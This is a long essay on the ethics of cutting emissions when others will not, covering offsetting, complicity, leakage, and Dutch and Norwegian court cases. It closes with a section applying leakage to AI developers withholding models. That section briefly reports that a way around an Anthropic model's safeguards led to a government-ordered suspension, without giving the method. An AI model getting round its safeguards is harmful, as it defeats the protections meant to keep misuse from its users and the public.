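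Broome recommends offsetting, which means paying for a project that removes carbon dioxide or prevents others from emitting it. Budolfson finds this inconsistent with the claim that emissions harm people. Suppose Ben enjoys throwing darts at Joe, so he pays someone who is already doing it to stop and takes that person's place. Joe is no worse off than before, but Ben has still wronged him.

An offset can't undo the particular storm that a drive triggers, but nobody knows whom that storm will hit, and a good offset returns everyone's risk to about what it was before the drive. So nobody can say that the driver and her offset have left them in more danger, whereas Joe knows that Ben has chosen to hurt him. Offsetting therefore makes more sense if emissions are wrong because they impose risk than if they are wrong because they cause particular injuries.

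### Fairness

If expected harm doesn't settle whether the drive is wrong, it could still be wrong for a reason unrelated to its effects. A passenger who rides a train without a ticket may cost the railway nothing, but other passengers can complain that she takes advantage of a service that exists only because they pay.

One version of this complaint is that joyriders use more than their fair share. People in the most energy-hungry countries emit 16 or 17 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, while the world average is about five. The fair-share complaint explains why a rich person's emissions seem worse than a poor person's, which the smallness argument can't explain, since both are tiny. But nobody has agreed on what the shares are. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom Budolfson quotes, thought that adding to pollution of this kind is wrongful only if it breaks the rules of an existing scheme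 for allocating it. It is also unclear what anyone gains if one person keeps to her share while the rest of the world takes more.

Cullity argues that when people are doing something worthwhile together, anyone who could join them has a reason to do so, even if one more participant makes no significant difference. He has in mind the people who already offset their emissions. If each of them prevents a quarter of a death, 400,000 of them would prevent about 100,000 deaths, and each would pay about $500 a year.

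Cullity argues that one person in a group of 400,000 can be required to do more than a 400,000th of the result would justify. If twenty people can rescue someone from a burning building together, each must try as hard as she safely can, not a twentieth as hard. He says that $500 a year isn't too much to ask of a member of a group that prevents 100,000 deaths, since it wouldn't be too much to ask of someone who could prevent them alone. He concludes that most well-off people who don't offset their emissions act wrongly.

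This shows how a small contribution can be a duty whether or not it has an effect by itself. It also answers Sinnott-Armstrong's preference for political action. Before 1956, Londoners with coal fires could have said that clean air was a matter for Parliament, and Cullity agrees that they should have campaigned for a law. But campaigning doesn't excuse people from joining in other worthwhile things that a group is already doing.

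The argument is less useful for deciding which group to join. On Cullity's figures, the 400,000 people would spend $8 billion over their lives, or $80,000 for each death they prevented, though they would also prevent many other serious harms. Budolfson points out that some charities, such as those that treat malaria, do much more good with the same money. Cullity accepts that someone who already spends everything she can spare on more important causes need not offset her emissions, but most people don't give that much.

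The argument also applies only if a group is already acting. Cullity says that if he were the only person who offset, there would be no compelling case for doing so. So this kind of fairness can't explain why anyone should go first. Baylor Johnson develops this point in his work on unilateral restraint.

### Complicity

Vance accepts that single emissions do no harm but still thinks the Sunday drive is wrong. In his version of the cliff story, the people pushing the car only want exercise, though they know that the person inside will die. A jogger sees that enough people are already pushing to send the car over and joins in, also for exercise. The jogger intends no harm and makes no difference, but clearly acts wrongly.

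Vance concludes from this that it is normally wrong to join a group that is doing severe harm if you intend or foresee the harm and could stay out without giving up much. This principle explains why the joyride is wrong but the drive to work may not be. Vance (2021), in *Justifying Subsistence Emissions*, defends the emissions people need to live by arguing that a single emission is harmless.

Sinnott-Armstrong had already considered a similar principle, using the example of an airport where everyone is talking and some passengers miss their flights because they can't hear the announcements. He doesn't think it's wrong to talk too, since the noise will be just as bad without him. Vance responds with a higher-stakes version. A passenger is carrying a kidney for a transplant, and the staff have handed out leaflets explaining that the noise could be fatal, but you still say loudly that you wish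 everyone would be quiet. Vance thinks most of us would disapprove of your talking in this case.

Perhaps we would, but Budolfson's ambulance case is almost the same, and he reaches the opposite verdict. The cases differ in how much a person sacrifices by holding back. Someone who lets the ambulance pass has to wait for the whole crowd to disperse, while the person in the airport gives up a pointless remark. If that explains the different verdicts, the size of the sacrifice matters a lot, and group membership may matter less than Vance supposes.

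It is also hard to say which of the driver's groups is the relevant one. She belongs to the people who drive for pleasure, the people who emit anything at all, and the people who vote for better climate laws. And the principle doesn't explain why leaving a harmful group matters if the victims are no better off for it. One answer is that people should care about what they take part in as well as what they change. That seems plausible for the jogger at the cliff, who has his hands on the car, but it is less obvious for a driver whose exhaust mixes with everybody else's.

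### Virtue

The drive might instead reveal a flaw in the driver's character, such as a lack of moderation or concern for others. This fits how we usually judge people, because we can't tell much about someone from one trip, but we can if they never give up anything for people they might harm. It also explains why a climate campaigner who takes joyrides seems to lack integrity, even if the campaign does a lot of good.

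Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the world would be better if people had green virtues, but he asks why driving for fun should count as a vice if it hurts nobody. This is a good objection, because wasting something is a fault only if there is a reason to save it. Virtue can explain why the driver's attitude matters once we know that emissions matter, but it doesn't show that emissions matter. Skjerve and Lavik similarly object that we want people to pollute less to reduce harm, not to improve their characters.

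### Helping without making the difference

In *How you can help, without making a difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that philosophers have been wrong to assume that an act that makes no difference does no good. Suppose people are filling a tank with water for a village in a drought, and each brings one cup. No villager could notice the difference a single cup makes, but if too few people bring cups, the tank won't be full enough by evening. In Nefsky's view, a person who brings a cup is helping, because the effort could still fail for lack of cups when she brings it. If the tank were already overflowing, another cup would be superfluous.

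This explains why cutting emissions can make sense while the outcome is uncertain, but would make less sense if disaster or success were certain. Skjerve and Lavik rely on a similar distinction. They describe a plane passenger dying of a nut allergy while another keeps eating peanuts, sure that it is too late for stopping to help. They leave open whether the second passenger has a duty to stop, but deny that climate change is like this. Nobody knows that the worst harm is now inevitable, because both the climate and politics could still turn out better.

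The strength of a reason to help is harder to judge. If the villagers will drink the same amount whether or not I bring my cup, I may reasonably ask why I should bring it instead of doing something that would certainly benefit someone. Nefsky gives a good account of what it means to contribute, but it doesn't settle how much a person should give up to do so.

### When there is little to lose

More recent arguments against frivolous emissions rest on how little the driver would give up. An act is wrong if there is a significant moral reason against it and no good moral reason for it. Expected harm, fairness, complicity and virtue each offer a possible reason not to take the drive, and only one of them has to be sound. The reason to take it is an afternoon's fun, which the driver could have in other ways.

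One advantage of this approach is that it doesn't depend on a single theory of what is wrong with emissions. It also challenges Sinnott-Armstrong, who grants that staying at home would be morally better, to explain why it is still optional if it would require almost no sacrifice.

He could answer that morality leaves some good acts to our discretion. Letting a stranger go ahead in a queue is kind, but people who don't are not doing wrong. For the drive to be wrong, then, the reason against it has to be significant, and whether it is depends on disputed estimates of harm and arguments about fairness and complicity. The fun of the drive also counts for something. And although skipping one drive is a small sacrifice, finding out which of our daily habits do harm and changing all of them can take a lot of time and attention.

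Even so, few people still defend the frivolous drive. Budolfson gives the most careful version of the argument that individual cuts are futile, but he applies it only to people who would have to make significant sacrifices, and he says explicitly that it doesn't excuse wasteful emissions. His argument could excuse someone who drives to work because there is no bus, but not someone who drives a gas-guzzler on a Sunday for fun and would be nearly as happy on a bicycle.

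## What is owed when others will not cut, or will emit instead?

When a country or company cuts its emissions, others may do nothing, or they may emit more as a result. If they do nothing, each tonne it cuts still does as much good, but it carries a burden that they ought to share. If they emit more, they cancel part of its cut. Philosophers usually treat the first case as a problem of fairness and the second as a problem of futility, but the best-known argument against acting alone mixes the two.

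### Johnson's pasture

The argument starts from the tragedy of the commons, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Herders share a pasture that will fail if too many animals graze on it. Suppose there are 100 animals. A herder who adds one gets the whole benefit and bears about a hundredth of the damage to the grass. If she removes one, she bears the whole loss and gets about a hundredth of the improvement. Other herders' animals can also eat the grass she spares.

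Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, argues that she has no duty to reduce her herd to a size that would be sustainable if everyone did the same, though many people think she does. No single herd is big enough to damage the pasture, so the only reason to hold back is to help prevent its collapse. But the other herders have no assurance that anyone else will hold back, and each can see that restraint would mostly benefit less scrupulous herders. She therefore can't reasonably expect to save the pasture by reducing her herd alone, and nobody has a duty to make a fruitless sacrifice.

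Her duty is to work for an agreement that limits everyone's use, such as a law or a treaty, and to obey it once it exists, even if some people cheat. Organising might fail too, but other herders can't take the benefit of it the way they can take the grass she leaves. Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, defends this kind of political action with the example of catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust. Every driver might gladly pay $300 for one if that brought clean air, but see no point in being the only buyer. A law that requires converters assures each driver that the others will buy them too.

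Johnson considers an awkward objection. Suppose people are throwing pebbles onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent man. No single pebble hurts him, and no single person can save him by refusing to throw, so Johnson's reasoning seems to allow everyone to throw. He replies that we already have an agreement not to contribute to killing innocent people, which covers throwing the pebbles. Herders have no such agreement about grazing, because it did no harm until recently. He also admits that he would judge a thrower more harshly if refusing took little sacrifice.

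This reply works less well for greenhouse gases. If emissions contribute to deaths, the agreement that covers the pebbles seems to cover emissions too. The estimates of expected harm also count against the premise that one person's use is harmless, since they imply that emitting a tonne less does some good whether or not enough people cut to prevent a disaster.

Leakage can be worse on a shared pasture than in the atmosphere. Other herders may use all the grass that one herder spares, which amounts to leakage of 100%. Johnson recognises that carbon dioxide is different, and says that one person's cut gives nobody else an incentive to emit more. This is slightly overstated, because using less fuel lowers its price and leads others to burn more, but at the 29% leakage rate in the earlier example, most of the cut remains.

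Johnson also excludes cases in which one user is big enough to damage the commons alone. His argument therefore applies to motorists and small firms, but is of little use to a government whose country produces a tenth of the world's emissions.

Other philosophers accept the duty to organise but explain it differently. Johnson derives it from a general duty to promote the common good, which doesn't specify how much time or money anyone must give. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, adds a duty to take reasonable precautions against harm one would otherwise contribute to. This makes the duty to organise harder to treat as charity, since a person who would add to the damage owes it to the victims to try to stop it. Björnsson, in *On individual and shared obligations*, argues that a group's obligation to solve a problem can oblige its members to help, at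 least when success is likely enough.

### Integrity and influence

Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in 2010 that a person who works for a collective solution should also reduce her own emissions, because integrity requires her private conduct to match her politics. *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hedberg 2018) defends a version of this argument, whose main attraction is that it doesn't depend on whether one person's emissions do harm. A climate campaigner who emits thoughtlessly is like an animal rights activist who lives on factory-farmed meat. Al Gore may still fly around the country to give climate talks, because those flights serve the cause.

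How much integrity requires of people depends on their commitments. The activist believes that nobody should treat animals this way, so every meal conflicts with her belief. A motorist may believe only that everyone should face the same limit on emissions. She can sincerely vote for that limit and keep driving until it exists, just as a supporter of higher taxes can wait for the tax to rise before paying more. Hedberg mentions a plantation owner who campaigns against slavery while keeping slaves, but freeing them would help each of them immediately, so hypocrisy is the smaller part of the wrong.

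Hourdequin also argues that personal restraint can persuade other people as well as save fuel. Drawing on Confucian philosophy, she objects to the picture of people as isolated players who take each other's behaviour as given. We watch each other, and we doubt a politician's commitment to the environment if he lives lavishly.

Johnson had already accepted part of this in 2003, when he thought that personal cuts could show a campaigner's sincerity and that pioneers who lived without cars could find out where a town most needed buses. In his reply to Hourdequin, *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (Johnson 2011), he agrees that people have an obligation to reduce their emissions, but only to a limited extent and in support of their main duty to organise. He still denies that they must cut to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same.

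If influence is the reason for cutting, visible cuts matter most. A minister may persuade thousands by giving up a private jet but nobody by turning down the heating at home. Integrity would require both cuts. The philosopher Thomas Hill described a case in which integrity is the only reason left to act: an old woman in Nazi Germany protests against the persecution of Jews, although people consider her a harmless eccentric and she can't expect to change anything. Her protest is admirable, but it is much harder to show that staying silent would have been wrong.

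### Ten parties and four defaulters

Suppose ten equally rich countries must together cut 100 units of emissions, so each owes 10. Four of them do nothing. If the other six each cut the 10 units they owe, they leave a gap of 40. To fill it, each of the six would have to cut another 6⅔ units, or 16⅔ each.

Philosophers call this partial compliance, and they disagree about whether the six owe the extra cuts. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), Liam Murphy argues that they don't, because helping others is a shared project and one person's failure to contribute can't increase the sacrifice that morality demands of the rest. David Miller reached a similar conclusion about justice in 2011. In his view, once the six have cut 10 units each, they have done what justice requires, and the victims' remaining complaint is against the four. The six may have humane reasons to do more, but nobody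 can demand it of them as a matter of justice.

The extra cost can grow faster than the cuts themselves, because countries make their cheapest cuts first. If the cost of each further unit rises in proportion to the number already cut, cutting 16⅔ units costs almost 2.8 times as much as cutting 10. If two of the six then refuse to cut more than their original share, the remaining four would have to cut 20 units each.

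Anja Karnein argued in 2014 that there is nonetheless a duty to take up the slack, and Zofia Stemplowska has also defended duties to do more than one's fair share. Karnein accepts that the extra burden is unfair, but the unfairness is between the six and the four. The people whose homes will flood had no part in it, so it is hard to see why they should suffer for it.

A rescue case makes this view attractive. Two children are drowning, and two adults could easily save one each. One adult walks away. The other pulls a child out and has time to go back for the second. If she stopped there, saying she had done her share, most people would be appalled. Her duty to the second child doesn't seem to depend on whether another adult refused to help or no other adult was there.

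But the rescue is over in minutes and only gets her clothes wet, while climate policy lasts for decades. If the six always fill the gap, the four have less reason ever to start cutting. Hoel's argument about bargaining rests on this worry, so the six might protect more people by making some of their extra cuts conditional on the four cutting too. This argument doesn't justify cutting less than 10 units, and it fails if the four would never have cut anyway.

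The answer also depends on how the harm arises. If each unit cut prevents a similar amount of damage, cutting 60 units prevents most of it. If the damage happens in full unless the countries cut all 100, cutting 60 prevents none of it, and the six bear the full burden of their fair shares for no benefit. In that case they should either cut the other 40 as well or put their effort into something else. For most climate damage the first assumption is closer to the truth, so doing a fair share is worthwhile even when nobody makes up the shortfall.

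If the leakage rate is 30%, the four countries that default also emit 18 units more in response to the other six's 60 units of cuts, so the world's emissions fall by only 42. To reduce them by 60, the six would have to cut about 86 units, or 14.3 each. Whether each owes the extra 4.3 depends on whether its fair share is to cut its own emissions by 10 units or the world's by 10. Murphy's principle concerns how much people must sacrifice, which favours counting what they cut at home. Someone who starts from the victims' claims will care more about the world's total emissions.

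Simon Caney's 2016 essay on non-compliance with climate duties lists six responses, which go beyond filling the gap or leaving it. They include lowering the target, reallocating the burden among those who comply, letting those who comply pass some of their burden on, compromising on other moral ideals, and getting more people to comply. Increasing compliance can make a large difference. If the six who comply persuaded two of the four who don't to cut 10 units each, they would halve the gap without cutting anything more themselves.

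Caney argues elsewhere that people and governments with the power to change others' behaviour have a responsibility to use it. This supports Johnson's duty to organise and gives a moral reason for measures such as a carbon border charge if they lead other countries to price carbon. A government with little influence over the four can't fulfil its duty this way, so the dispute about taking up the slack matters more for it.

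### The replacement argument

Fair-share theories assume that a country's own cuts do some good. The replacement argument denies this.

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed both this excuse and the smallness argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In his most famous example, which is about smallness, 100 people in a village on the edge of starvation each have a bowl of 100 beans. One hundred bandits arrive, and each steals one villager's lunch. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl, so no bandit does anyone noticeable harm, but the villagers still starve. Glover concludes that we should count a fraction of a harm even when nobody could notice it, so each bandit is still responsible for the equivalent of one lunch.

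A bandit may say that another man is waiting to take his place. Counting fractions doesn't resolve this objection, because although his share of the theft is a whole lunch, the villagers lose the same number of beans if he stays at home. Vogel suggests that we blame the bandits largely because they plan the raid together, and that we would judge hungry strangers less harshly if each took a few beans without knowing about the others. That may explain why a gang is worse than a crowd of motorists, but it doesn't show what a member of the gang would achieve by refusing.

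Glover's example of replacement is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Bernard Williams had described a similar case two years earlier. George is an unemployed chemist with poor health and small children. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The colleague points out that the research will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the post will probably go to a man with no scruples, who will pursue the work with more zeal.

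Because the rival is more zealous, George's refusal would make the outcome worse. If George would have produced 100 units of dangerous research and his rival produces 120, the leakage rate is 120%. A utilitarian, who judges acts by their total effect on people's welfare, should therefore tell George to take the job, especially since his family needs the money. Williams thought this answer was wrong, or at least far from obvious. In his view, each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves, and it is an attack on George's integrity to require him to set aside his deepest commitments whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

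### Leakage of 30%, 100% and 120%

Suppose an oil company is deciding whether to leave in the ground some oil that would release 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. It may expect other producers to replace part of the oil, all of it, or all of it with something dirtier.

| Leakage rate | Extra emissions elsewhere | Change in global emissions | Effect on the outcome-based reason to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
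| 30% | 30 tonnes | −70 tonnes | Weaker by 30% |
| 100% | 100 tonnes | None | Gone |
| 120% | 120 tonnes | +20 tonnes | Reversed |

If the leakage rate is 30%, the replacement argument doesn't excuse the 70 of every 100 tonnes that others wouldn't have emitted. Anyone who cares only about emissions should want the company to extract the oil if the rate is 120%, because leaving it in the ground would then increase total emissions.

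The company will rarely know the leakage rate. If it thinks 30% and 120% are equally likely, the average is 75%, and abstaining saves 25 tonnes in expectation. The outcome-based reason to abstain disappears only if the average reaches 100%.

A leakage rate below 100% can still affect what the company should do. If abstaining costs it €5,000, each tonne of emissions prevented costs €50 with no leakage, about €71 at a rate of 30%, and €500 at 90%. At a rate that high, the company might do more good by extracting the oil and spending the profit on cheaper ways to reduce emissions, though few companies that use the replacement argument offer to do this.

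High leakage for each company separately also doesn't imply high leakage for all of them together. Suppose each of ten companies could truthfully say that the other nine would replace its oil if it stopped producing. If all ten stopped, none of them would be left to replace the oil. Each company has this excuse only because the others keep producing, so they have reason to seek an agreement to stop together, as Johnson would recommend.

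### What remains when replacement is complete

When the leakage rate is 100%, setting an example isn't a separate reason to abstain. If a company's refusal persuades another to leave oil in the ground, others emit less than they otherwise would, so the leakage rate was actually below 100%. Any reason to abstain when the rate really is 100% must concern something other than total emissions.

One such reason is that victims have rights. A hired killer who knows that a colleague will take the contract if he refuses still does wrong by accepting it. Johnson says that murder differs from grazing because each murder has its own victim and because a murderer who holds back prevents a death. When a replacement is waiting, holding back does not prevent the death, so the wrong must lie in what the killer does to his victim. Budolfson's dart-thrower, who pays another man to stop and then takes his place,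 wrongs Joe in the same way.

It is less clear that an oil company wrongs anyone in this sense. The killer chooses a particular person, who can demand that he stop, whereas the company adds to a risk that billions of people face. If leakage is 100%, each of them faces about the same risk even if the company abstains. They could still object that the company has no right to be the one that endangers them, but this objection is weaker when nobody knows whom its emissions will hurt.

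Responsibility for the consequences is a firmer ground for obligation. A locksmith who opens a stranger's door for a burglar can't escape blame by saying that another locksmith would have done it, and the owner can still ask her to hand over her fee and help pay for what the burglar took. Similarly, an oil company could owe compensation for the harm its product does, even if refusing to sell it would have prevented none of that harm. This gives the company a reason to pay the victims, but not necessarily a reason to stop selling oil.

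Someone might also refuse only because she won't take part. Glover named this position after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian novelist, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover distrusted it because it can put keeping one's own hands clean ahead of what happens to everybody else. At 100% leakage this criticism has little force, since nobody else is worse off for her refusal.

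At 120% replacement, each of these reasons has to justify leaving the victims worse off, and even Williams didn't think integrity could always do that. In his other case, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and a captain will have all twenty killed if he refuses. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, although he denied that this was obvious. A principled refusal is easier to defend when it adds 20 tonnes of carbon dioxide than when it leads to nineteen more deaths.

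### Urgenda

Courts have had to decide how much legal weight these excuses carry. The environmental group Urgenda won an order requiring the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government argued that the country's share of world emissions was very small and that the problem needed a global solution, but the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019.

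The court held that each country is responsible for its own part. If a government could escape responsibility by pointing to its small share or to other countries' inaction, nearly every government could do the same. The court also reasoned that the world can emit only a limited amount of greenhouse gas before warming becomes dangerous, so no reduction is negligible. This resembles the reply to Johnson that emitting a tonne less does some good whatever others do.

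The 25% figure came from the lower end of a range that scientists and governments had discussed for rich countries as a group. The court didn't lower the figure to reflect other countries' failure to cut emissions, and it didn't require the Netherlands to make up for that failure. The result resembles the fair-share view, although the court was applying human rights law and did not have to decide whether rich countries owe more than their share.

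The government also raised leakage, claiming that companies would move to countries with laxer rules. In 2018 the appeal court in The Hague found that the government hadn't shown this would happen. The Dutch courts therefore rejected the leakage argument largely for lack of evidence, whereas they rejected on principle the excuse that others won't cut.

### Shell

The replacement argument had more success in a case against a company. In 2021 a Dutch district court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, after the environmental group Milieudefensie sued. The target included emissions from customers burning Shell's fuel. Shell argued that competitors would take its place. The court said this wouldn't relieve Shell of its own responsibility, and doubted that others would replace everything Shell stopped producing.

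The appeal court in The Hague annulled that judgment on 12 November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) explains that the court based this duty on the standard of care that Dutch law requires of everyone, including companies. But the court found too little scientific consensus on the percentage by which a company like Shell must reduce its customers' emissions, and it refused to impose the 45% target.

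The court also doubted that the target would reduce emissions. Shell sells a lot of fuel that it buys from other producers. It could meet the target by giving up part of that trade, and other companies would take over the sales. Drivers would buy the same petrol from a different station, so emissions wouldn't fall.

That reasoning is sound for resale. A shop that stops selling fuel doesn't reduce the world's oil supply or anyone's wish to drive, so leakage should be close to 100%. A producer that leaves oil in the ground does reduce supply, and by the supply-side formula, others replace only part of it. The judgment therefore gives oil producers less support than it first seems. The court also accepted that Shell had a duty even though it thought the order would be ineffective, so it treated replacement as a reason against one remedy, not as an excuse for doing nothing.

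Milieudefensie appealed. At the Supreme Court hearing on 22 May 2026, Shell again argued that a binding target would be ineffective and counterproductive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) forecasts a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027.

In April 2026 Milieudefensie brought a second case, challenging Shell's plans to produce more gas and maintain its oil production. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands NGO files lawsuit against Shell* (2026) reports that Milieudefensie points to Shell's interest in 700 untapped oil and gas fields. The replacement argument is a weaker answer to a claim about new fields than to a claim about sales, because the oil and gas in new fields are still in the ground.

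### Norway's oil fields

The newest ruling on who must count the emissions from exported fuel came on 13 November 2026, when Norway's Supreme Court declared the government's approval of three North Sea developments invalid. According to the court's official summary, Høyesterett's *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (2026), the judges unanimously held that the authorities must assess the emissions from burning the oil and gas before they approve a field. By six votes to five, they held that the assessment must also include the combined emissions from other Norwegian fields already approved.

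*Norway's Top Court Invalidates Approvals Of Offshore Oil Fields* (Drugmand, 2026) quotes the climate policy scholar Fergus Green as saying that courts from Britain to Australia have rejected the view that exported fuels are "someone else's climate problem". But the Norwegian ruling doesn't forbid the fields or require production to stop. The ministry has to reconsider them using a proper assessment and could approve them again.

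Leakage is likely to be central to that assessment. Gross emissions are all emissions from burning the fuel, while net emissions subtract those from fuel that other producers would have supplied anyway. Norway's national human rights institution, NIM (2026), told the court in a written submission that the ministry reported both figures for the three developments in May 2026 but treated net emissions as the most relevant. The court's summary contains no rule on which figure should decide the matter.

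In evidence published by Greenpeace (2025), the economist Taran Fæhn criticised the Norwegian government's calculations of net emissions. These depend on three uncertain estimates: how oil and gas markets respond to Norwegian production, how other energy markets respond, and how clean the competing producers are. Fæhn argued that the government's assumptions consistently understated net emissions, and that the probability of more Norwegian oil reducing net emissions was close to zero. If that is right, leakage from leaving the oil in the ground is almost certainly below 100%, so the claim that others would produce it anyway can excuse only part of the oil's emissions.

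## When an AI developer holds back, what moves to its rivals?

Economists can estimate how much oil other producers would pump in Norway's place because they have decades of data on prices and output. There is much less evidence about AI, and it consists mainly of measurements of how far some developers trail others, and a few cases from 2026 in which a company withheld a model or had to withdraw one.

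A developer that holds back may lose customers, researchers, investors and computing chips to its rivals. Rivals that gain these can build dangerous models sooner, which is called capability leakage. But rivals also learn from what a leading developer publishes and sells, so they may slow down if it stops doing so.

### Customers and revenue

Customers can move within hours. Many AI companies accept requests in the same format, so a programmer can often switch to a rival's model by changing a line or two of code. The rival may also be cheaper. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot charges half as much for that model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, although one widely used index scores them close together, at 55 and 58.

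Customers help pay for the next model, so losing them to a rival can shift capability too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real revenue brings in more investment. It also suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead on some tasks by training directly on feedback from their users. If that is right, a customer who leaves a careful developer for a rival gives the rival training data as well as money.

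How many customers leave depends on what the developer gives up. A developer that stops training new models but keeps selling its old ones will lose few customers at first, and more as its rivals' products improve. One that withdraws its best model will probably lose some immediately. One that keeps only a narrow ability, such as writing attack software, out of its products may lose hardly any, because most customers never wanted that ability.

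### Researchers, investors and chips

Researchers who change employers take knowledge with them that a rival can't get from published papers. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several from OpenAI, Google and Apple for a new superintelligence team. But Meta attracted them with very large pay offers, and their employers hadn't paused, so this doesn't show how many would leave a developer that did. Researchers can also move towards caution, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI partly because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety.

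Investors seem to regard rival developers as substitutes. When Anthropic had to suspend its best models in June 2026, shares in its Chinese competitor Zhipu rallied. The analyst Lizzi Lee told Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, that the market had "immediately understood the opening". A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, but it doesn't pay for any research until the company does so. A voluntary pause could also frighten investors away from the whole industry if they took it as a sign that governments would soon step in.

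A developer that cancels a training run frees the chips it would have used. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that AI developers often rent their computing because data centres with tens of thousands of chips are expensive to build. A cloud company could therefore rent the unused chips to a rival. The supply of chips is almost fixed over a few months, so the rental price would fall until somebody used them, as happens with oil when producers sell the same amount at any price. But that customer might be a bank running an existing model rather than a rival training a new one. The developer could also keep the chips to serve its own customers or do safety research.

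If an American developer holds back, the chips it frees up would probably help other American companies most, since US export controls restrict what Chinese developers can buy. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), the security executive Pukar Hamal argues that China lacks both the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model.

### How far behind the followers are

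Most published measurements compare closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so having plenty of chips evidently isn't enough to catch up.

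The gap depends on when it is measured, because it is the number of days since a closed model reached K3.1 Pro's score of 337. It was 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that. It does not predict when an open-weight model will reach 368, the score of the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Lee and Barry (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of 4 to 7 months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The two organisations use different tests, so Epoch's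 figure doesn't mean that the gap has widened again.

Across abilities in general, the gap has been fairly steady. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. But followers can prepare for tests whose questions are public, which may make them look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on the public ones and 8–10 months on the private ones. A leading company may also reach a given level long before it releases anything, so the gap between what developers can build could be longer than the gap between their products.

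For a developer considering stopping alone, the nearest rivals are other companies with closed models. On the index that Willison cites, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 in October 2026. If one of these companies had withdrawn its model, customers could have bought something about as good from the other two the same day. The gap between closed and open-weight models matters more if all the leading companies stop together, and it also matters because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

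A short gap is not itself leakage, since it doesn't show whether rivals would speed up or slow down in response to restraint.

### What followers learn from the leader

Competitors can read a leader's papers, study its products and learn from its announcements what is possible. They can also use distillation, which means training their own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. Distillation is cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

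A leader that withholds its next model cuts off part of this supply. Suppose rivals would normally match the model g months after its release. Let d be the share of their speed that comes from learning from it, and r the proportion by which they speed up because they gain customers, researchers, money or chips. If the leader withholds the model, they need

T = g / ((1 − d)(1 + r))

months to match it. With a normal gap of three months, this gives:

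| Share of speed from learning (d) | No speed-up | 20% speed-up | 50% speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 months | 2.5 months | 2.0 months |
| 25% | 4.0 months | 3.3 months | 2.7 months |
| 50% | 6.0 months | 5.0 months | 4.0 months |

Leakage is positive below three months, because rivals get the capability sooner than they otherwise would, and negative above three months, because they get it later. Rivals who get a third of their speed from the leader would have to increase their remaining speed by half to get the capability at the same time as before. The formula is crude because it treats all rivals as one and assumes that the leader's withheld model would have helped them at a constant rate. But it shows why the size of the gap can't settle the question.

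Both d and r are hard to estimate. *America First* calls for measuring how much foreign models owe to American ones, which would come close to d. A recent episode gives a rough idea. Chinese developers attracted little attention for about two months after Moonshot released Kimi K3, during which American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Some people concluded that open-weight developers had depended on distillation all along. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) answers in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot then improved its model anyway. Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own design innovations.

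Raschka's figures support this answer. K3 was 95 days behind at its release and K3.1 Pro only 64. If Moonshot had relied mainly on fresh American outputs, the lag should have grown. So d is probably not close to 100%. It could still be substantial, because Moonshot may have had older outputs to train on, the defences may have missed some distillation, and the company could still see what American products could do. Chinese developers were also less quiet than in the story, since Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August.

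### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

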